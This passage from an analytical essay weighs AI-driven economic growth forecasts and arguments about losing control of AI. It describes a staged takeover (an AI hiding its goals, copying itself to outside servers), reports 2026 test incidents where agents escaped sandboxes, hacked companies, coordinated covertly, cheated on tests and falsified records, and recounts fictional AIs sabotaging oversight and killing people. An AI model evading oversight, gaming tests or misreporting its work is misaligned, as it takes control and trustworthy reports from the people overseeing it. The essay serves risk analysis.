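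*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) stresses that explosive growth can't continue unless automation is complete, because people eventually become the limiting factor. This fits the table, in which every gain is finite. But a later slowdown would make little difference to someone living through a 100-fold increase.

Physical tasks are the most likely to stay human. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people do without thinking, such as walking over rubble, are harder for machines than chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model. If computing power is limited, people keep some physical work because automating it costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. That condition is hard to meet, because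 the human body is a machine that does all of these tasks.

A shortage of robots might also matter less than it seems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could draw up designs and direct people to carry them out by hand, and that the rewards for automating manual work would be huge once it became the main limit on output. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the boundary between human and automated tasks keeps moving as the economy gathers more data and machines. Either alone gives only finite growth, but together they make output rise without limit in a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

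The same models make different predictions about wages. If people still do a few essential tasks, their work becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and a plumber could become very rich. If AI can do every task, a worker can't charge more than it costs to use AI instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. Whether people could live well without wages depends on who owns the machines and how governments share the income.

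### Land, laws and limited demand

Some inputs, such as land, can't be manufactured. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, which is a rough test, research makes up for these fixed inputs and growth still accelerates if they account for less than 32% of production. But the test assumes that people can partly replace a scarce input with something else. If every motor needed the same amount of copper, the copper supply would limit how many could be built until someone designed a different motor. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. Investment delays of a few years lower the growth rate only slightly in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, but they would matter to a forecast for 2030.

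Governments could also hold back growth by restricting large training runs, forbidding the use of AI in courts and hospitals without human supervision, or using copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that restricted AI would give up too much money and military power. They mention Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left despite a ban, until Parliament gave up the restrictions.

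That example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict one at home. By the bottleneck argument, a government wouldn't need to restrict very much to limit growth. If laws kept people in charge of a quarter of all tasks, the table's maximum gain would fall from 100-fold to 16-fold. Doctors, lawyers and civil servants would have strong reason to ask for such laws.

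The last objection is that people might not want so much more. They already have enough food, and many would prefer a human teacher or priest. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that for everyone in a rich country to live as its wealthiest residents do, output would have to rise by orders of magnitude, even with no new products. That seems right about how much people could consume, but it assumes they would have the money. One economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected weak demand if the gains went mostly to the rich. A preference for human service is also a bottleneck like any other, because it leaves some tasks to people whatever machines can do.

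Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance. That estimate seems fair given their arguments, since none of the objections is decisive but several could be true at once.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people to put numbers on all this between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had five groups:

- 69 economists
- 27 employees of AI companies
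- 25 researchers on AI policy
- 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the American public

The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 2.5% of the 4,866 experts invited made it into the final sample, so they may not be typical. However, weighting the economists to better match the profession hardly changed the results.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a good assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, no freelance programmer or paralegal can compete with it, and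 robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They answered before most of the year's advances and might well give the rapid scenario more now. They then forecast the American economy both as they really expected it to be and as it would be if the rapid scenario came true. Karger and colleagues combined the two AI groups as "AI experts". These are the median forecasts, with growth averaged over the five years to 2050:

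| Group | Expected growth, 2050 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time, so a fall to 55% would be large. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. But growth of 3.5% is slower than the 4.1% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and even the AI experts expected growth far below 30%.

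The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be at least 7% and a 10% chance that it would be 1% or less. One economist entered −100% as the low forecast because of the risk of catastrophe.

Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about how fast AI would advance accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounted for 16%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Economists who expect the rapid scenario can therefore still expect very different economies, though some of them may have imagined different AI systems.

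### Why such mild growth?

Respondents imagined machines that surpass people at most tasks, yet they forecast growth close to post-war rates. The bottleneck formula shows how mild these forecasts are. Economists expected about 2% growth in the slow scenario, and their forecasts imply that the economy would be about 40% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the formula, AI produces a gain of that size by taking over about 16% of tasks, or 29% with the most severe bottlenecks the formula allows. But in the rapid scenario, AI could already do most tasks as cheaply as people by 2030.

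One explanation is that economists think the obstacles outside the laboratory are very strong. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Their forecasts of AI use also fit this view, since even in the rapid scenario they expected people to use generative AI for only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

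The survey may also have missed a boom, because it asked only about growth in the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Automation might cause very fast growth in the 2030s that ended by 2045. One respondent gave this reason for a modest forecast, writing that growth would fall once industries had adopted the technology. The 40% figure above assumes a smooth path between the two periods, so it would be too low if many other respondents reasoned the same way.

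The other explanation is that many respondents did not really imagine the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues raise a version of this, noting that the survey displayed past data prominently and that people may have kept their forecasts too close to it. The job forecasts are stronger evidence for this explanation. Economists expected care and service work, which includes shops and transport, to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. But in that scenario robots do household tasks better than most people, and driverless taxis are far safer than human drivers. Although some customers will pay for a human carer, it is much harder to see why they would pay for a human delivery driver.

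Economists who thought the rapid scenario relatively likely forecast 3.3% growth in it for 2030, while those who thought it unlikely forecast 3.5%. This similarity is also suspicious, since we might expect people who had thought hard about such a world to differ more from those who had dismissed it. But it is weak evidence, because 2030 is so close that slow adoption could keep growth down in anyone's forecast.

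Both explanations are probably partly right. The economists' reasons are good for the next few years, and the slow response of the wider economy so far supports them. For 2050, the economists would need to explain why competition hadn't pushed businesses to use AI workers that were cheaper and better for 20 years, and their published reasons mostly don't do this. The forecasts are therefore useful evidence about the early effects of AI, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which it can replace nearly everyone.

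Later forecasts are somewhat higher. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Because this survey asked different people and covered all advanced economies, the higher forecasts don't show that anyone changed their mind.

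### The American economy in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate. That is faster than economists expected for this decade even in the rapid scenario. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth also passed 4% in a quarter of 2023, when few businesses had changed anything because of AI. Part of the strength in 2026 came from building data centres, which adds to output whether or not the AI they run ever makes anyone more productive.

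Productivity growth is a better test, and it looks ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the recent average of about 1.9%. This is consistent with both models. Acemoglu's 0.07% a year is far too small to see in figures that vary this much. The explosive model also implies little change at this stage, because AI cannot yet replace most workers. Productivity statistics can even look worse at first, when companies spend on retraining and reorganisation that the statistics don't count as investment.

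Pay and benefits for employees came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the country earns from production. The explosive model implies that this share will fall, since more income would go to chip owners. But Acemoglu also expects it to fall, and it could fall because a few companies are making unusually large profits.

Evidence about jobs is just as mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. Another study found that wages in exposed parts of the American economy had not dropped.

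Several years of productivity growth at 5% or more, with businesses buying AI in place of staff, would be strong evidence for the explosive model. Slow growth would be much weaker evidence that AI is safe. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, growth figures would not help anyone foresee the catastrophe.

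## How people could lose control of AI

An AI takeover might come without economic warning, so judging the risk means looking at how one might happen. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, traces the worry to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from people. People could lose control suddenly, to systems that work against them, or slowly, by handing over decisions that they later find they can't take back.

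### The steps of a sudden takeover

A sudden takeover requires four things to happen:

1. An AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.
2. It seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. It outmatches human defences.
4. People fail to correct it in time.

Suppose a company trains an AI to raise sales, but the AI learns to pursue a high sales figure whether or not anyone buys anything. Getting money and computing power and stopping staff from changing its goal would all help it raise the figure. It therefore behaves well while people are watching, copies itself to outside servers, and acts openly only when nobody can switch off every copy.

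The best-known case for expecting people to lose control of AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, but developers don't write the model's goals, and many different goals could produce the same performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. An AI might satisfy the goals it acquired in training in ways just as far from what its makers wanted.

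The analogy shows that this could happen, but not that it will. Developers can test and retrain a model many times, whereas evolution could not detect the problem with sweeteners and start again. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence, and for devoting one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. A more sympathetic review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, also found that the book proves less than it claims.

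The claim about power is better supported. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable agent can usually achieve its aims better with more resources and with nobody able to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts a takeover by such an agent with a nuclear accident, because the agent would try to outwit the people responding to it, while radiation is hard to clean up but doesn't work against them.

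However, the argument is much weaker for modest goals. An AI that only has to book a hotel room by six o'clock gains little from controlling a government. The danger comes from AI with ambitious, long-lasting goals. Companies have a reason to build such AI because it could run a business for years without supervision.

In discussing how to correct mistakes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Adler's review of their book explains that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in tests, so a probe can still crash in the real atmosphere, as the Mars Polar Lander seems to have done. People can likewise test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but it may behave differently once it could succeed. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI might keep behaving well long after release because rebelling is not yet worth the risk.

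The comparison with a probe assumes a single decisive moment. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should misbehave first, and people could respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Carlsmith points out that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have chosen not to clone humans. If automated research makes AI improve very quickly, people would have less time to respond.

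*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examined the leading arguments that people would struggle to switch off an advanced AI, and asked whether they support fears of a catastrophe. It suggested that a clearer view of the problem may undermine traditional arguments for existential risk. But it also found that some proposed solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make an AI more expensive or reduce its performance. A company that used these solutions could fall behind one that didn't.

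### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Main reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | Progress could be slower |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Specialised tools might do the same work without planning |
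| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Tests could reveal many of the problems |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents could prompt a response first |
| The damage grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is a long way from total defeat |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | The AI might create a good future anyway |

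Multiplied together, these give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The original number was never very stable, since it ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried lower and higher values for each premise.

The premises about building such AI look much stronger than they did in 2021. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and companies compete to sell agents that make and carry out plans. If we treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, the risk rises to about 10%. The remaining uncertainty is whether people can keep control of what they build.

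### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive advanced AI and argues that each faces a serious difficulty.

The science might be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI could help to improve itself, and that it might not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons. The advances of 2026 have made it less likely that AI will remain too weak to threaten humanity.

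People might instead ban AI that could destroy them. But they disagree about whether the danger is real, the technology is very profitable, and a country that stops gives its rivals the lead. An accident could change minds, but small accidents, which are likely, persuade few people, and one large enough to persuade everyone might leave no one alive to pass a ban. Accidents with other technologies have had mixed effects. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and no country has banned them.

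This creates a problem for safety research, because if engineers stop an AI from destroying a small city, the public may never support the ban that would have stopped a later AI from destroying everyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that engineers should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban. They recommend planning in advance how to use an accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

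An extremely powerful AI might also leave people alone out of indifference, even if it weren't good. It might, for example, care only about abstract mathematics. But even that AI would need electricity and chips that people also want, and it might resist their attempts to control it. Companies would also have little use for an indifferent AI, so they would then build one that was more useful and perhaps more dangerous.

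The remaining possibility is that people detect dangerous systems and disable them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne object that every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a switch that might jam, and that small risks add up. Safety methods would also sometimes lag behind new capabilities. If the safeguards did work, developers would have a reason to build more powerful systems, which might defeat those safeguards.

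This objection depends largely on the length of time considered. *AI Survival Stories* is about whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. If the risk of disaster were 0.1% each year, humanity would have a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years but a 94% chance of lasting the next 60. Imperfect oversight could therefore be enough to protect people alive today, unless the yearly risk rises quickly as AI improves.

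The paper also counts humanity as surviving if AI takes political control but leaves people free in their personal lives. Someone could therefore expect humanity to survive in one of these ways and still expect people to lose control.

### When multiplying is misleading

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each protection fails. They give examples of people with different views:

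| Person | AI hits a limit | A ban works | AI is harmless | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Suppose someone can't decide whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right and gives each a 50% chance. On average, this person gives each protection a 50% chance of working, the same as the moderate optimist. But their estimated chance of destruction is about 33%, halfway between 0.01% and 66%, compared with the moderate optimist's 6%.

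The difference arises because the protections tend to succeed or fail together. Once AI has passed every scientific limit, escaped a ban and turned out to be hostile, this person should be almost certain that the pessimist was right, and should put the chance that oversight will work at about 10%, not 50%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct answer if people make this adjustment at every step, but Carlsmith warns that they may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds.

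Carlsmith's own premises could be linked in the same way. If AI turns out to be good at deception, it is more likely both to pass its safety tests and to hide its plans after release. Someone who estimated those chances separately would underestimate the combined probability.

The total can also be too low because it covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith gives several examples in which a premise is false and things still end badly, such as researchers building a dangerous system out of curiosity even though nobody had much incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these, but that still leaves out disasters in which AI doesn't seek power at all. If a separate route had a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the total risk would rise from 5% to about 15%.

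Splitting the argument into many steps also biases the estimate downward, because people rarely feel sure enough to give any claim more than 90%, and six claims at 90% multiply to only 53%. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5%. This is mildly reassuring, although someone who has already settled on a number will tend to reach it again.

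### Is an intelligent AI a powerful one?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a clever AI could not necessarily defeat human defences. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI could devise a perfect plan for running a country and still be unable to carry it out, because people decide which accounts, machines and weapons it can use. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI that disastrously misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one.

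They therefore put more effort into limiting what an AI can do than into perfecting its goals. Engineers already have ways to do this, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and adding automatic cut-offs.

Comparisons between animals support the distinction between intelligence and power. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate, and that a person without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of human power comes from tools, culture and cooperation.

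But AI can use tools and cooperate too, and it can use some kinds of intelligence to get power. For example, a system good enough at hacking can obtain access nobody gave it. And if an AI behaves well only until people trust it, its record in small jobs will look excellent. Limits on access are still a good idea, since they make a takeover harder whatever the AI's goals are, but they work only as long as the AI can't get round them.

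### The incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, several AI systems got round their restrictions. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes the most striking case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software when the models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

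OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart. METR later found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They divided up the work and looked for ways to cheat on the test, and some ran experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the group. They also falsified some of the records of what they had done.

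Other companies had similar incidents. Veiga reports that three Anthropic models broke into three outside organisations during tests, and that Meta disclosed its own case in August.

These cases are strong evidence that AI can behave in ways its makers don't intend. The models broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The OpenAI case also gives some support to the claim about power, since the agents acquired internet access, allies and influence over their own test results because these things were useful. In 2025, critics of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly ask for evidence, and some now exists.

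The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could take over. OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had reduced their safeguards to find out how much they could do. Veiga notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the Anthropic cases too. The models seem to have been trying to complete the task or get a good score, which is different from having a lasting plan to control people. They broke into particular companies, and nobody has shown that they could have kept their access if people had made a determined effort to remove them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, found that AI showed early signs of some of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one.

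The incidents are mixed evidence about whether people can correct AI in time. Investigators worked out what happened at Hugging Face, and no catastrophe followed. But Franzen also reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems turned a neglected German programmers' wiki into a message board and left roughly 18,000 posts. Researchers made this public only afterward, in September, and then found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used without permission. A more capable group of agents might do far more before anyone noticed.

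### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September, Amodei said he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet" using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the damage could grow as AI became more powerful.

Security experts in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, disagreed about how realistic this was. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought swarms of AI agents could already do billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel thought the idea of a malicious swarm was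 "far-fetched".

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute raised the best objection, which is that an AI swarm needs far more computing power than an ordinary botnet. If the agents run on a company's servers, the company can cut them off. If they run on a model that anyone can download, someone still has to pay for the chips. That cost would limit a criminal gang, but it might not limit a swarm that could steal computing power from the machines it broke into. Most ordinary computers could not run a leading model, so the agents would have to capture data centres, whose owners would probably notice.

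Amodei's deadline falls between March and September 2027, so it is too early to test the prediction. Even if it comes true, the predicted damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be less than the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that damage on the $1 trillion scale would lead to humanity permanently losing power. People could disconnect networks, replace machines and run essential services by hand while they recovered. The threat would be very different if a swarm could also stop them from doing this.

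The reaction to the incidents is some evidence about whether accidents lead to restraint. Amodei called for slower development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed and made the same promise. This response was faster than *AI Survival Stories* might lead one to expect after a near miss. But giving evaluators access doesn't slow a training run, and President Trump played down the need for the government to restrain AI.

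### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both need enough consent to keep operating. AI could remove these needs one by one.

People could lose control of AI even if nobody seizes power and each AI does exactly what its user asks. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing companies staffed by AI. A strike by office workers would hardly reduce that revenue. If the army and police also relied on machines, officials would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would take advice from AI because it was better than anyone else's, and voters would get most of their information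 from AI too.

The changes would reinforce one another. A company that kept human managers would lose business to faster rivals, and those rivals could spend their profits lobbying for rules that suited them. AI could also produce most books, films and arguments, and ideas could then spread because they suited machines or held people's attention, whether or not they helped anyone. A country that wanted to slow down would fear falling behind its neighbours.

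Some oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and several such governments give their citizens very little say. But Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, as today's democracies would when AI arrived. However, Norway still needs its people to work, run its ministries and defend the country.

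*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a different kind of slow disaster, which it calls "accumulative" risk. Many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights, each weaken society's ability to cope with the others, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" risk, which comes from a sudden event such as a takeover.

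Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both expect gradual change, but their accounts imply different warning signs. In Kulveit's account, institutions may work better than ever while people matter less to them, as in a country with excellent services and meaningless elections. Kasirzadeh describes institutions that work worse and lose people's trust, so the warning signs could include repeated blackouts, fraud and political crises.

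### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that both accounts treat the public as passive and include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. Jedlička thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, because technologies that disrupt people's lives have repeatedly met organised resistance.

The English Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win protection from AI. Jedlička expects more resistance because many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stricter rules and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls companies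 and public debate.

People may also react before the most powerful AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. If enough people expect superintelligence and fear it, they may pass laws or start conflicts that delay or prevent it.

The criticism is good, but the examples don't show that resistance would work. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and mechanised production later spread across the world. Strikes give workers power because employers need them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to change that. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios had no other way to get good scripts. A strike by people whom AI had already replaced would not harm their former employers, so resistance would have to come earlier.

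Conflict could also make matters worse. Jedlička acknowledges that a government might suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt began. People who depend on AI for their income, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might side with the AI. Jedlička describes more possible futures without forecasting which is most likely, so the paper gives reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but not to dismiss it.

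The gradual account has gaps too. It assumes that AI will replace most human work, but the evidence on jobs so far is mixed. It also assumes that institutions look after people mainly because they need them, and the treatment of pensioners suggests otherwise. Most pensioners no longer work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote, and because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Legal rights and family feeling can also protect people who produce nothing. But pensioners live in societies where other people still work, and nobody knows whether these protections would last if almost nobody did.

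The claim with the least support is that people would lose control permanently. A government that regretted relying on AI could take decisions back while it still had officials who knew how to make them. It would probably become slower and poorer than its rivals for a time, which voters might accept if other countries did the same. Taking control back would be far harder if AI already ran the army, or if nobody under 50 had ever done the work. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think people might wait that long, but no country has come close enough to that point to show whether they would.

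## Would losing control mean rapid death?

"AI takes over", "most people die" and "they die quickly" are three separate claims, although people often combine them under the word "doom". If a government handed its decisions to AI and could never take them back, it would have lost control, but its citizens could still be alive.

A takeover leads to mass death only if the AI has some reason to kill people, or does something lethal and doesn't care enough to prevent the deaths. Those deaths are rapid only if the AI can kill billions of people quickly and manage without them afterwards. An AI that took over could instead keep people as workers for decades, or damage the food supply so badly that people died out over several generations.

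Mass death doesn't require a takeover. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone, including as an unintended side effect of industrial progress. A war fought with AI-designed weapons could also kill billions while human generals stayed in command. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* notes that extinction is narrower than "existential risk", which also covers people permanently losing power.

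### The case for sudden death

Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. It starts from an AI far more intelligent than people. Its goals give no weight to human life, and power would help it achieve them. Any hint of its intentions would give people time to switch it off, retrain it or build a rival, and the AI would expect them to try. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to seem friendly until it could act openly against people and almost certainly win.

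Suppose an AI's attack would have a 60% chance of success today and a 99% chance in a year. If people have a 5% chance of discovering the plan during that year, waiting gives the AI a 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94% chance of winning. An AI that cared only about whether it eventually won would wait.

Yudkowsky also argues that such an AI could soon do without human infrastructure. It would need only an ordinary connection to the outside world and a few people who helped without knowing what they were building. In the essay's example, the resulting technology spreads unnoticed and then acts everywhere at once. Yudkowsky thinks losing to a superintelligence would be at least as deadly as a scenario in which everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

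The argument for concealment is good, and it doesn't depend on any particular weapon. The claim about infrastructure is much weaker, because a new technology normally takes many failed experiments, and an AI in hiding would have to run them unnoticed. Yudkowsky points out that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, which AI has since largely done. That is a good reason not to underestimate AI, but predicting a molecule's shape is a much smaller achievement than building a new technology that works the first time.

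Waiting also only makes sense if the AI expects to still be in use. If its developer were 50% likely to replace it within the year, waiting would give it a 47% chance of winning, which is worse than attacking at once. Companies replace their models often, so a misaligned AI might act early, with a plan that could easily fail. It would have less reason to do so if it expected its replacement to share its goals.

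### The race ending of *AI 2027*

That is what happens in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario with two endings. In the autumn of 2027, researchers at an invented company find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose it. They describe the signs in a memo, which someone leaks to a newspaper. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests.

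By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It could perhaps seize power openly, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it gains influence through excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2028 it persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI persuades the Chinese government of the same thing about America. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

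In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed AI. The treaty is a sham, because the new AI serves the goals of the two old ones. Meanwhile most diseases have cures, people live on a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. By 2030 its factories have filled the space available to them. The AI builds around people for about three months, finds them too much of an obstacle, and kills nearly everyone within hours, then uses drones to kill the survivors.

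The deaths in this story are sudden, but people lose control long before. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the deaths. The AI kills people because it wants the land, not because it fears them, since by then they are no threat.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present the race ending as one possibility among many, and in their other ending people slow down and stay in control. The race ending requires the committee to ignore good evidence and two hostile AIs to cooperate when one could have exposed the other. In the story, the Chinese AI sees what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. Yudkowsky expects real superintelligences to make such deals too, because he thinks they could check one another's promises in ways that people couldn't. Nobody has shown that they could, and a failed deal would give people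 a warning.

### Why an AI in power might kill people

An AI might kill people to remove opponents. During a takeover, it might carry out threats to make governments surrender, or kill large numbers of people if it had no other way to stop them from fighting back. This is more likely with a weaker AI, since a very powerful one could control people without killing them. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would remain dangerous even after losing, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that even several AI guards for every living person would take only a small fraction of the AI's resources.

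An AI might also want what people depend on. Plants and animals contain energy, and land can hold factories. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Some people reply that the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth.

People could also die as a side effect of economic growth. An economy that doubled every few months would produce enormous heat and pollution, and an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to keep the air breathable or the oceans cool. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, argued in reply to Soares that this was much more plausible than people dying because of solar collectors.

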